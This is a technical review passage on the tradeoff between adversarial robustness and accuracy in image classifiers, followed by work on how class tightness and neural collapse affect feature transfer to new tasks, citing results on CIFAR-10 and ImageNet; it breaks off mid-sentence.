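Adversarial training can make a network less accurate on ordinary images, even though the perturbed images it uses are correctly labeled. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show how this can happen even when a perfectly accurate and robust solution exists.

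The analysis uses linear regression, in which the model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. There are fewer examples than weights, so many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Training picks the set with the smallest Euclidean length. This rule models how neural network training favours some solutions over others that fit equally well.

Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, so the correct weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with label 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1), which are wrong only for x₁. If we add the example (1, 1, 0), whose correct label is also 1, the first two weights must sum to 1, and the smallest such weights are 0.5 each. The weight for x₁ has improved, but the weight for x₂, which was correct, is now wrong.

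The net effect depends on how large the two inputs usually are. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the average squared error is the sum, over inputs, of the squared error in the weight times the average square λ of the input. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 9, the error is 1 before the extra example and 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5 after it. For true weights θ₁ and θ₂ with a positive sum, the extra example raises the error whenever

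λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂)

The damage comes from having too few examples and from preferring small weights regardless of how much each input varies. It disappears if all the inputs vary equally or if there are enough examples to determine every weight. In this case, one more example, (1, 0, 0), would be enough.

If the same mechanism operates in neural networks, adversarial training should reduce accuracy less as the labelled training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had reported almost the reverse, with adversarial training raising accuracy when the training set was small and lowering it when the set was large. Both patterns may be parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that, in a simple model with a weak attacker, the loss of accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks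 to zero.

### Why robust self-training removes the effect

Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy is robust self-training, a method that other groups had introduced to improve robustness. It uses extra images that nobody has labelled:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images and use it to label the unlabelled ones.
2. Train a new network on both sets, with a loss that rewards correct labels and predictions that stay the same under perturbation.

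In the linear example, the second step still requires the first two weights to sum to 1. Among the weights that satisfy this, it picks those whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. In these inputs, x₂ is usually larger than x₁, so changing its weight alters the predictions more. The method therefore puts most of the weight on x₁.

| Training | Weights | Average squared error |
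|---|---|---|
| Original example only | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| With the extra example | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.5 |
| Robust self-training | (0.9, 0.1, 1) | 0.1 |

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, a model trained with robust self-training never has a higher standard error than the ordinary model. Its robust error equals its standard error, which is the lowest that robust error can be.

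Neural networks do not meet these conditions, and there the method reduced the cost without removing it. The researchers added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy at 8/255 with projected gradient descent:

| Training | Extra images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
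| Robust self-training, adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Without extra images, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by 7.9 points. When both networks use the extra images, the drop is 4.6 points, and robust accuracy is 12.7 points higher than without them. At small budgets, robust self-training was more accurate than standard training for every size of labelled training set, although standard training did not have the unlabelled images.

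The loss of accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. When the attacker could only rotate and shift the images, robust training raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

### Whether robust classifiers must be more complex

More data cannot help if the network is too simple to represent a robust classifier. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) distinguishes this possibility from two others in the literature, that learning a robust classifier takes more examples and that it takes more computation.

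In Nakkiran's first example, each input number equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. A linear classifier can add up 40,000 such numbers. The sum averages 800 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker who changes each number by up to 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000 and reverse it. But a classifier that first rounds every number to +1 or −1 undoes the attack and loses no accuracy.

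Rounding is not a linear operation, and Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier remains vulnerable on this task. A linear classifier that reads a single number withstands the attack but is right only 51% of the time, and reading more numbers makes it more accurate but easier to fool. This trade-off comes from the restriction to linear classifiers, since the data allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

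Robustness can also require far more computation than rounding. In another of Nakkiran's examples, the label is the result of a very hard calculation on a string of bits, and one additional input encodes the answer so faintly that an attacker can erase it. An ordinary classifier can read the answer from that input, but a robust one must do the calculation, which can take exponentially longer.

Yang and colleagues' MNIST results fit this explanation. Their smaller network reached 97.54% standard accuracy with TRADES at β = 6, compared with 99.20% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on the training images was also only 97.50%, which suggests that the network was too small for the task. Their larger network lost no accuracy with TRADES, reaching 99.59% compared with 99.51% after ordinary training.

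Network size explains less of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, where the adversarially trained network fitted nearly all the unmodified training images but still did badly on new ones. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that robustness to most gradient-based attacks tends to increase with model complexity, but that simpler models could be more robust to Pixle, an attack that uses only the network's output scores.

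The theorem by Morris and colleagues complements Nakkiran's argument because it allows classifiers of any complexity. However, it limits only the distance between the most robust decision boundary and the most accurate one. If many images lie near the boundary, a small shift could still change many labels.

Morris and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for finite training sets, but it requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, where d is the number of input dimensions and C is between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR images and ε = 8/255, that number has more than 6,900 digits. The true requirement may be far lower, because photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, but the theorem does not guarantee that a realistic training set is large enough.

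### The present size of the cost

The table gives the average loss of standard accuracy, relative to ordinary networks, for each dataset and budget in Bunzel's comparison, which covers 186 robust networks.

| Dataset and budget | Average standard / robust accuracy | Most robust network, standard / robust | Cost, same or related architecture | Cost, same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 87.49% / 53.44% | 93.6% / 75.28% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
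| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 91.79% / 76.36% | 95.51% / 87.28% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 66.61% / 32.12% | 75.13% / 44.78% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 73.12% / 46.69% | 78.80% / 62.12% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

The comparisons are approximate. Bunzel took the ordinary networks' accuracies from published sources instead of retraining those networks under matching conditions. About half the robust networks had no published counterpart with the same architecture, and only 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 networks had one. About a quarter of the robust networks for CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity budget used additional training data, which may make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is.

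One caption in Bunzel's paper gives the range of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 27–64%, which appears to be a mistake because the paper's text lists 75.28%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues had already reported 73.71% under AutoAttack at the same budget, with 93.68% standard accuracy, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The newest entry on the RobustBench leaderboard dates from 2024.

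Recent changes to the training method alone have brought small gains. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images so close to the decision boundary that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget changes the model's prediction. Using weaker perturbations on these images during training improved standard accuracy and hardly affected robustness. Wang and colleagues conclude that full-strength perturbations on these images complicate the boundary for no benefit.

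Their full method combines weaker perturbations with an extra loss term. On CIFAR-10 with a large network, it reached 87.54% standard accuracy and 51.76% under AutoAttack, compared with 87.49% and 50.96% for plain adversarial training. With a smaller network, the gains were 0.8 and 1.2 points.

### How far more data and computing power can go

Bartoldson and colleagues' result of 73.71% came mainly from scale. They trained a very large network on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic images from generative models that imitate CIFAR-10. To choose the sizes, they first trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted formulas to the results. For images of perfect quality, one of these is

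L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the loss on test images, with and without an attack, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, and E is the loss that would remain if both grew without limit.

The formulas helped the researchers use computing power more efficiently. They predicted that the previous record-holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation on more data, scored about 1 point higher under attack. With good synthetic images, it is best to enlarge the network and the training set at roughly the same rate.

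The formulas also predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. The largest training run used somewhat more than 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extends the curve almost a billionfold beyond the measured runs. It also assumes the same type of network and training method, TRADES, and a better method could change the curve.

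### Attacked images that no longer show their class

To find out why some error might remain at any scale, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some showed no clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, as if the attack had turned one kind of object into another.

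The three people were right on about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images and did considerably better on the originals. If they could also have recognised the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit of 90%. The match is suggestive, but it depends on three testers from the team and on an assumption about images they never saw. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, so the test does not measure how people would do against attacks designed to fool people.

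The invalid images weaken the claim that photographs of different classes are well separated at this perturbation size. No CIFAR-10 image lies within 0.212 of a training image from another class, yet changes of only 0.031 can make a picture look like a different kind of object to people. The distance to the nearest dataset image from another class is therefore a poor measure of how far a picture is from looking like that class. The result also undermines Raghunathan and colleagues' argument that human vision proves a fully robust and accurate classifier exists, because that argument assumes people cannot see the perturbations.

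Invalid images account for only 727 (28%) of the network's errors under attack. The other 1,902 images it got wrong were still recognisable by the researchers' rule. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy only from 73.71% to 79.49%.

### How much of the loss each explanation covers

The evidence that limited data and scale cause the loss of accuracy is strongest on CIFAR-10. In Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training with the original 50,000 images gave 87.3% standard accuracy, 7.9 points below ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 93.68%, 2.7 points below the 96.4% that Raghunathan and colleagues got from an ordinary network with 500,000 extra images. By this rough comparison, more data and scale closed about two-thirds of the gap. But the best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5%,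 almost 6 points above Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

Robust accuracy rose at the same time, from about 46% to 74%, even though the later test used a stronger attack. If the earlier results had been the best trade-off the data allowed, robustness could have improved only if standard accuracy fell. Training therefore limited the early results much more than the data did.

The effects of data and network size are harder to separate, because Bartoldson and colleagues increased both. Size alone seems to contribute less, since a network with fewer weights and more data beat the previous record-holder. Recent changes to the training method, with data and network held fixed, have added about a point or less.

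Some of the remaining gap may come from a real conflict in the data. If an attack can make a picture of a horse look like a deer, a classifier that still labels the picture a horse will mislabel any real deer that looks the same. The share of invalid images does not measure the resulting loss of accuracy, which depends on how often such lookalikes occur among unmodified photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that attacks during training create invalid images. If so, adversarial training would teach the network some wrong labels, and choosing perturbations better could avoid that part of the loss.

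The loss of accuracy is much larger on CIFAR-100, at about 14 points for matching architectures. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so a shortage of data could explain the difference. But many of its 100 classes also look alike, and faint patterns may matter more for telling them apart. The published averages are not enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

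## The view that tighter classes make features less useful for new tasks

The alternative losses raise ImageNet accuracy but make features less transferable, and Kornblith and colleagues attribute both effects to reduced within-class variation. Tighter classes are easier to tell apart, but tightening removes differences between examples of the same class, and this is over-compression if a later task needs those differences.

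### Measuring how tight the classes are

Kornblith and colleagues measure tightness with an index called class separation, or R². It uses the cosine distance between two sets of features x and y, which is 1 − x·y/(‖x‖‖y‖). This distance is 0 when the features point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Then

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

Here d_within is the average distance between two images of the same class, and d_total is the average distance between any two images, weighting every class equally. If the features carry no information about the class, the two averages are equal and R² is 0. If the feature vectors within each class all point in the same direction, as in full neural collapse, R² is 1.

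A small example shows how a high R² can hurt a later task. Suppose the source task is to tell animals from vehicles, and the target task is to tell large things from small ones. Each thing is represented by a two-dimensional feature vector of length 1. The vectors for animals point right and those for vehicles point left, at an angle θ above the horizontal for large things and θ below it for small ones. The features are therefore (±cos θ, ±sin θ), where the sign of the first number gives the source label and the sign of the second gives the target label.

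Two images of the same class coincide half the time. Otherwise they are at an angle of 2θ, which gives a cosine distance of 1 − cos 2θ, or 2 sin²θ. The average distance within a class is therefore sin²θ. Over all pairs of images, the cosine similarities average to zero, so d_total is 1 and R² = 1 − sin²θ = cos²θ.

Now suppose that each classifier reads its number with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.2:

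| θ | R² | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.50 | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| 30° | 0.75 | over 99.99% | 99.4% |
| 20° | 0.88 | over 99.99% | 95.6% |
| 10° | 0.97 | over 99.99% | 80.7% |

Tightening the classes from 45° to 10° barely helps the source task but lowers performance on the target task by 19 points. This result depends on the noise, because without it a linear classifier could fully compensate by multiplying the second number by a large factor. The noise represents the variation between images in a real network's features that is unrelated to the target label. Tightening does harm only if it shrinks the useful differences more than it shrinks this noise.

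### Nine losses on the same network

Kornblith and colleagues compared nine loss functions. They tuned each one for ImageNet accuracy, then used it to train eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet from different starting weights. They then tested how well the networks' fixed features transferred to eight other datasets, including food, bird species, car models and pets.

Plain softmax cross-entropy was the baseline. The alternatives work in different ways:

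- Label smoothing, dropout on the penultimate layer, a stronger penalty on the final layer's weights and a penalty on large logits each add something to softmax cross-entropy.
- Logit normalisation rescales the logits to a fixed length. Cosine softmax replaces each logit with the cosine similarity between the features and that class's weights, divided by a number τ called the temperature, plus a constant for the class.
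- Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and squared error pushes each logit towards a set value.

The table lists the losses from the loosest classes to the tightest, with fixed-feature accuracy on three of the target datasets.

| Loss | ImageNet | R² | Cars | Birds | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 55.4% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 53.6% | 92.9% |
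| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 52.3% | 92.5% |
| Dropout | 77.5% | 0.461 | 54.7% | 53.6% | 92.6% |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8% | 0.517 | 45.4% | 50.7% | 92.0% |
| Stronger final-layer penalty | 77.7% | 0.572 | 50.3% | 51.5% | 92.4% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 48.1% | 92.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 45.4% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 21.8% | 84.7% |

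Ranking the losses by class tightness (R²) almost exactly reverses their ranking by average target accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.93. ImageNet accuracy predicts transfer much less well. Sigmoid cross-entropy and cosine softmax both reach 77.9% on ImageNet, yet their features differ by 19 points on Cars. Squared error gives by far the tightest classes and the features that transfer worst, but its ImageNet accuracy is not significantly better than that of softmax. In these results, tighter classes go with worse transfer whether or not they come with higher ImageNet accuracy.

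The size of the harm depends on the target task. Cosine softmax lowers accuracy by 23.6 points on Cars, where the classes differ in small details, but by only 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, which has ten broad classes.

The effect appeared even though none of these networks had fully collapsed. Using Papyan and colleagues' measure, which falls to zero at full collapse, Kornblith and colleagues found values of 21.2 for softmax, 9.0 for label smoothing and 2.7 for the logit penalty. Differences in training length do not explain the result, since the differences between the losses appeared early in training and their order mostly held. With softmax, class separation peaked at epoch 32 and then fell, while with the other losses it levelled off or kept rising.

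Inception v3, an older design, shows the same pattern as ResNet-50. Moving from softmax to cosine softmax raised its R² from 0.356 to 0.666 and lowered its accuracy on Cars from 64.4% to 38.0%. The pattern also holds for images unlike those in ImageNet. On a large set of chest X-rays, softmax features were the best for detecting four of five conditions and tied for the best on the fifth.

*MaxSup* (2025) repeated the comparison for label smoothing alone. With label smoothing, fixed-feature accuracy fell from 70.21% to 64.50% on a bird species dataset and from 90.96% to 84.84% on flowers. A modified form of label smoothing, designed to avoid tight classes, recovered about half of the loss on birds and two-thirds on flowers.

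### One loss at different temperatures

The nine losses differ in many ways, so something other than tightness could explain the correlation. Kornblith and colleagues therefore trained networks with a single loss, cosine softmax, and changed only its temperature.

| Temperature τ | ImageNet | R² | Cars | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% | 93.6% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 58.5% | 91.2% |
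| 0.03 | 77.5% | 0.475 | 51.8% | 87.4% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| 0.06 | 77.5% | 0.693 | 33.3% | 72.7% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% | 63.2% |

A higher temperature τ gives tighter classes because training keeps pulling an image's features toward the class direction long after the network classifies the image correctly. Suppose the features have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the weights of the correct class and 0 with those of the other 999. Without the class constants, the loss is log(1 + 999·exp(−0.6/τ)). At τ = 0.02 this is already about 10⁻¹⁰, so moving the features closer to the class direction would reduce it by almost nothing. At τ = 0.08 the loss is 0.44, and raising the similarity to 0.9 cuts it to 0.013.

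The table shows a trade-off between τ = 0.01 and 0.03, where tighter classes raise accuracy on ImageNet, the source task, by 2.6 points and lower Cars accuracy by 11.1. Between 0.04 and 0.08 there is no trade-off, because ImageNet accuracy stays the same while Cars accuracy falls by another 19.4 points. A researcher who tunes τ for ImageNet accuracy alone could pick a value in this higher range that makes the features much less useful for new tasks, without noticing.

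ImageNet accuracy can also rise without tighter classes. AutoAugment, a method that trains on automatically chosen distortions of each image, raised the accuracy of softmax networks from 77.0% to 77.7% but barely changed R², from 0.349 to 0.353. Combining AutoAugment with the alternative losses improved accuracy further, whereas combining the losses with one another gave no meaningful improvement. Kornblith and colleagues infer that the losses all work by a similar mechanism and that augmentation works by a different one. The conflict with transfer therefore comes from improving accuracy by tightening classes and need not apply to other methods.

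### When tight classes do little harm

Fine-tuning removes nearly all of the difference in accuracy between the losses. After fine-tuning, average accuracy over the eight target datasets was 86.2% for softmax, 86.4% for the best alternatives and 85.1% for the worst. On Cars, softmax and cosine softmax both reached 91.3%, although their accuracies had differed by 23.6 points when the features were kept fixed. Some differences remained on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, where softmax reached 63.4% and cosine softmax only 56.9%.

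To find out why, Kornblith and colleagues compared networks layer by layer, measuring whether two networks represent the same pairs of images as similar. Networks trained with different losses were much alike in the first two-thirds of their layers and differed only in the later ones, which are also the layers that fine-tuning changes most. So the choice of loss seems to have little effect on most of what the network learns, and the harm to transfer is concentrated in the late layers, which supply the features for fixed-feature transfer.

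Pets is an exception even with fixed features. Six of the eight alternative losses match or slightly beat softmax on it, probably because 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. With no further training, an ImageNet classifier labels 71.2% of the pet images correctly when its predictions are translated into breed names. The same method gives 4.0% on Cars.

Kornblith and colleagues tested this explanation by making the target task identical to the source task. They discarded the final layer of each network and trained a new one to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 40,000 images that the network had not seen in training. The order of the losses reversed, with softmax features doing worst and features with tighter classes doing substantially better. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that tight features are overfitted to the source classes rather than to the particular training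 images.

Results on altered versions of ImageNet agree with this. When the labels stayed the same but the images were sketches, paintings or corrupted photographs, the alternative losses almost always did slightly better than softmax. Other work defends tight classes more broadly. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) uses collapse to explain why networks can learn new classes from a few examples, and *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) cites evidence that collapse measured on the target data is associated with better transfer.

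### Why the distance between tasks matters

If tight classes help when the tasks share their labels and hurt when they do not, the harm should grow as the tasks become less similar. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining* by splitting ImageNet into a source task of 652 classes, mostly living things, and a target task of the other 348, which were man-made instruments and devices.

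They measured tightness with the discriminative ratio:

φ = D_inter / D_intra

D_inter is the average squared distance between class averages, and D_intra is the average squared distance from an image's features to its own class average. Like R², φ rises as the classes tighten.

Over 300 epochs of ordinary training, φ on the source classes kept rising. Accuracy on the target task rose at first but fell after about 210 epochs, while source accuracy was still improving. When Wang and colleagues split the 1,000 classes at random, so that both tasks contained animals and objects, the late fall disappeared. Hui and colleagues similarly found that checkpoints (saved states of a network during training) with tighter classes on the training images transferred worse to MNIST and CIFAR-10.

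Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem. It says that once φ on the source classes passes a threshold, tightening them further makes the target classes harder to separate, and that the threshold is lower for more distant tasks. The argument has four steps:

1. Take two images of the same target class. Let P be the probability that the source classifier puts both into the same source class. P is high for similar tasks and low for distant ones.
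2. If the source classifier puts them together, treat them as being as close as two images of one source class. If it does not, treat them as being as far apart as two images of different source classes.
3. Let ψ be D_inter for the target classes divided by D_inter for the source classes. Then φ_target = ψ / (P/φ_source + 1 − P).
4. Tightening the source classes raises φ_source and so shrinks the denominator, which helps. But it also lowers ψ, because the averages of the target classes move closer together relative to those of the source classes. The target task suffers when ψ falls proportionally faster than the denominator.

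For example, suppose φ_source doubles from 1 to 2. If P is 0.9, the denominator falls from 1 to 0.55, and the target classes become easier to separate unless ψ drops by more than 45%. If P is 0.1, the denominator falls only to 0.95, and a drop of just over 5% in ψ makes the classes harder to separate.

The weak point is the claim that ψ falls. Wang and colleagues take it from another group's experiments rather than deriving it, and say that it holds in most cases. The second step is also only an approximation. The theorem explains why distance between tasks would matter if tightening the source classes pulls new classes together, but not why tightening should do that.

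*How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. It analyses a two-layer network trained with a single step of gradient descent, which is simple enough to solve mathematically. With two equally common training classes, the main part of what the network learns depends on an input x only through β·x, where β points from the average input of one class to that of the other.

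The features of a new class with average input μ then cluster more tightly as the magnitude of β·μ increases. When this magnitude grows for two new classes, they become easier to separate if they fall on opposite sides of the boundary between the training classes, and harder to separate if they fall on the same side. If two inputs have the same value of β·x, the learned part responds identically to both, so only the network's random starting weights can produce different features for them.

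Size plays this role in the example of animals and vehicles. The source task ignores size, so large and small animals fall on the same side of the boundary. A two-layer network after one training step is much simpler than a fully trained ResNet, but Yoo and colleagues found matching behaviour on standard image datasets. New classes usually formed better clusters when they came from the same domain as the training classes. Adding related classes to the training set improved the clusters, but adding unrelated ones did not.

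### Letting a discarded layer hold the tight classes

If the harm is confined to the last layers, one remedy is to add layers during training and discard them afterwards. The added layers form a small network, called a projector, between the encoder, which researchers reuse, and the final classifier. The loss acts directly on the projector's output, so the tightest classes can form there. Projectors were already common in self-supervised learning, which trains networks on images without labels.

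Wang and colleagues added a projector with two fully connected layers to ordinary supervised training. After 100 epochs, the projector raised accuracy on the instruments task from 55.9% to 63.1%, and after 300 epochs, from 54.4% to 64.1%, so transfer no longer declined late in training. When they trained on all of ImageNet and tested fixed features on 12 other datasets, the projector raised average accuracy from 75.89% to 81.68%. With full fine-tuning on all the target data, the gain was only 0.56 points, which again suggests that the damage is mainly in late layers.

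The encoder's classes were looser with a projector, as the theory predicts. In a comparison of projector designs, φ on the source classes fell from 2.03 with no projector to 1.12 with a full one. But looseness does not explain all of the benefit, because a minimal version with no fully connected layers had the loosest classes (φ = 1.05) and still did two points worse than the full projector. The full projector also halved the correlation between different features, so part of its benefit may come from less redundant features.

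The source accuracies show what happened to the trade-off:

| What researchers tested on the source task | Source accuracy |
|---|---|
| Network trained without a projector | 80.8% |
| Network trained with a projector, projector kept | 80.2% |
| Network trained with a projector, encoder only | 78.2% |

The whole network is nearly as accurate with a projector as without one, while the encoder alone loses 2.6 points. In this experiment, the projector's output suits the source task and the encoder's suits new tasks, so someone who needs to do both can keep the projector and use both outputs.

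Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, enforce this division deliberately. They fix the projector's weights in the symmetrical arrangement of neural collapse, which encourages tight classes there. In the encoder they add a penalty that keeps features apart:

L_reg = −(1/N) Σ_n log( min over i ≠ n of ‖z_n − z_i‖ )

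Here z_n is the encoder's output for image n, scaled to length 1, and N is the number of images in the batch. The penalty grows without limit as any image's features approach those of its nearest neighbour, so the features of a class cannot shrink to a point.

Three kinds of network were trained on 100 ImageNet classes, and their fixed features were tested on eight other datasets. The measure of within-class variation falls towards zero as the features collapse.

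| Network | Features | Within-class variation | Source accuracy | Average target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Ordinary training | 0.77 | 87.82% | 50.46% |
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 84.48% | 58.15% |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 87.38% | 33.64% |
| ResNet18 | Ordinary training | 1.11 | 84.62% | 50.58% |
| ResNet18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 79.86% | 52.28% |
| ResNet18 | Projector | 0.34 | 83.86% | 36.92% |
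| ViT-Tiny | Ordinary training | 2.47 | 68.22% | 47.32% |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.77 | 66.06% | 47.37% |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.75 | 67.96% | 36.47% |

In every network, the encoder performs better than the projector on new tasks but worse on the source task. The projector is also better at flagging images from unfamiliar classes, which is another reason to keep it. But the gain over ordinary training ranges from 7.7 points for VGG17 to 1.7 for ResNet18 and almost nothing for ViT-Tiny. ViT-Tiny's within-class variation more than doubles, so more variation is evidently not enough by itself to produce a substantial gain.

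Even the VGG17 gain depends on another design choice. Harun and colleagues used group normalisation, which rescales features using only the image itself, instead of batch normalisation, which uses averages over many training images. With batch normalisation, their method reached 48.04% on the target tasks, less than ordinary training. Group normalisation increased within-class variation, so it may have helped by loosening the classes. It may also help more directly, because averages computed on ImageNet can be wrong for other kinds of image.

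Projectors can do more than move the conflict between tight classes and transferable features. In *No Reason for No Supervision*, Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2022) combined projectors with multi-crop, which trains on one large and several small crops of each image. They discarded the projector after training and scored the encoder on ImageNet and 13 target datasets. The transfer score is an average of log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) for accuracy p, and higher is better.

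| Training | ImageNet | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| No multi-crop, no projector | 76.6% | 0.10 |
| Multi-crop | 79.7% | 0.25 |
| Multi-crop, projector with 1 hidden layer | 79.8% | 1.15 |
| Multi-crop, projector with 2 hidden layers | 78.6% | 1.31 |
| Multi-crop, projector with 3 hidden layers | 77.5% | 1.33 |

The projector's first hidden layer greatly improves transfer without lowering ImageNet accuracy, even when the projector is removed. Deeper projectors bring back the trade-off, since each extra layer improves transfer slightly but lowers ImageNet accuracy by more than a point. Sariyildiz and colleagues trained more than 100 networks, and several beat the previous best results on either transfer or ImageNet accuracy, but none was best on both. Adding a projector therefore removes only part of the encoder's trade-off between the two.

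The choice of temperature may explain some of the avoidable part. These networks used cosine softmax with a temperature of 0.1, higher than any value Kornblith and colleagues tested. In their experiments, temperatures above 0.04 harmed transfer without improving accuracy. The first hidden layer may largely be undoing damage that a lower temperature would have prevented.

Sariyildiz and colleagues also measured the average distance between images of the same class. On ImageNet, projectors increased this distance and multi-crop reduced it, yet both improved transfer. On the target datasets, within-class distance had no strong link to accuracy. R² might behave differently because it compares within-class distances with the distances between classes. Still, training with multi-crop made source classes more compact and improved the features for new tasks.

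## The view that tighter classes help networks learn new tasks

Some researchers think tight classes let a trained network learn new classes from a handful of labelled examples, which is called few-shot learning. If each class forms a small cluster far from the others, one or two examples are enough to locate it. Examples from a broad cluster may all come from one edge of it and lead to classification errors.

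### A measure for pairs of classes

In *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, Galanti, György and Hutter measure tightness with the class-distance normalized variance. For two classes whose features have averages μ₁ and μ₂, it is

V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

Var₁ is the average squared distance from the features of the first class to μ₁, and Var₂ is the same for the second class. As classes tighten, V falls towards zero and R² rises.

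The earlier example of animals and vehicles shows why it matters which classes V is measured on. With the features at 45°, each source class has a variance of 0.5 and the squared distance between their averages is 2, so V is 0.25. Moving the features to 10° tightens the source classes and lowers their V to 0.008, but it raises V for the target classes, large things and small things, from 0.25 to 8.0.

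A low V on the target classes makes few-shot learning easy. Suppose a classifier gives each image the label of the nearer of two class averages. It can mislabel an image only if the distance from the image's features to their own class average is at least half the distance between the two averages. If the two classes have equal variance, Chebyshev's inequality shows that the probability of this is at most 4V, so the error rate is at most 4% when V = 0.01.

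In practice the classifier has to estimate each class's average from n labelled examples. For k classes, Galanti, György and Hutter show that its average error is at most 16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n). With five classes and five examples of each, this bound is 76.8V, so V must be about 0.01 or less for the bound to be below 80%, the error rate of random guessing. The bound is much lower if the features are normally distributed.

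### How collapse could carry over to unseen classes

Their argument has four steps:

1. Training makes V small on the training images of the source classes.
2. V is then also small on new images of those classes. The possible gap shrinks roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of training images per class.
3. V is also small on average for new classes. The possible gap here shrinks roughly as 1/√l, where l is the number of source classes.
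4. A small V on the new classes means that a few examples are enough to learn them.

The third step is to treat each class as a draw from a large pool of possible classes. Training on more classes should then help a network generalise to new classes, just as training on more images helps it generalise to new images.

This step requires the source and target classes to come from the same pool. It also requires the feature averages of any two classes in the pool, including unseen ones, to stay well apart, because the bound divides by the smallest gap. Galanti, György and Hutter acknowledge that nothing guarantees this separation, and critics of tight classes argue that training can merge unseen classes, such as two car models.

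In a follow-up, *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, Galanti, György and Hutter (2022) concede that their earlier assumptions may be hard to justify in practice. They prove a weaker claim, that a low few-shot error on the source classes carries over to new classes even if collapse does not. Collapse matters in the new proof only because it makes the few-shot error on the source training images small. The proof still requires the source and new classes to come from the same pool, and they describe the bounds as typically loose.

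### What happens with more source classes

The first of these papers also tests the prediction about the number of source classes. The researchers trained networks on 5 to 60 classes from each of several image datasets and froze the features. They then built tasks from five unseen classes, with five labelled images of each, and trained a linear classifier. As the number of source classes grew:

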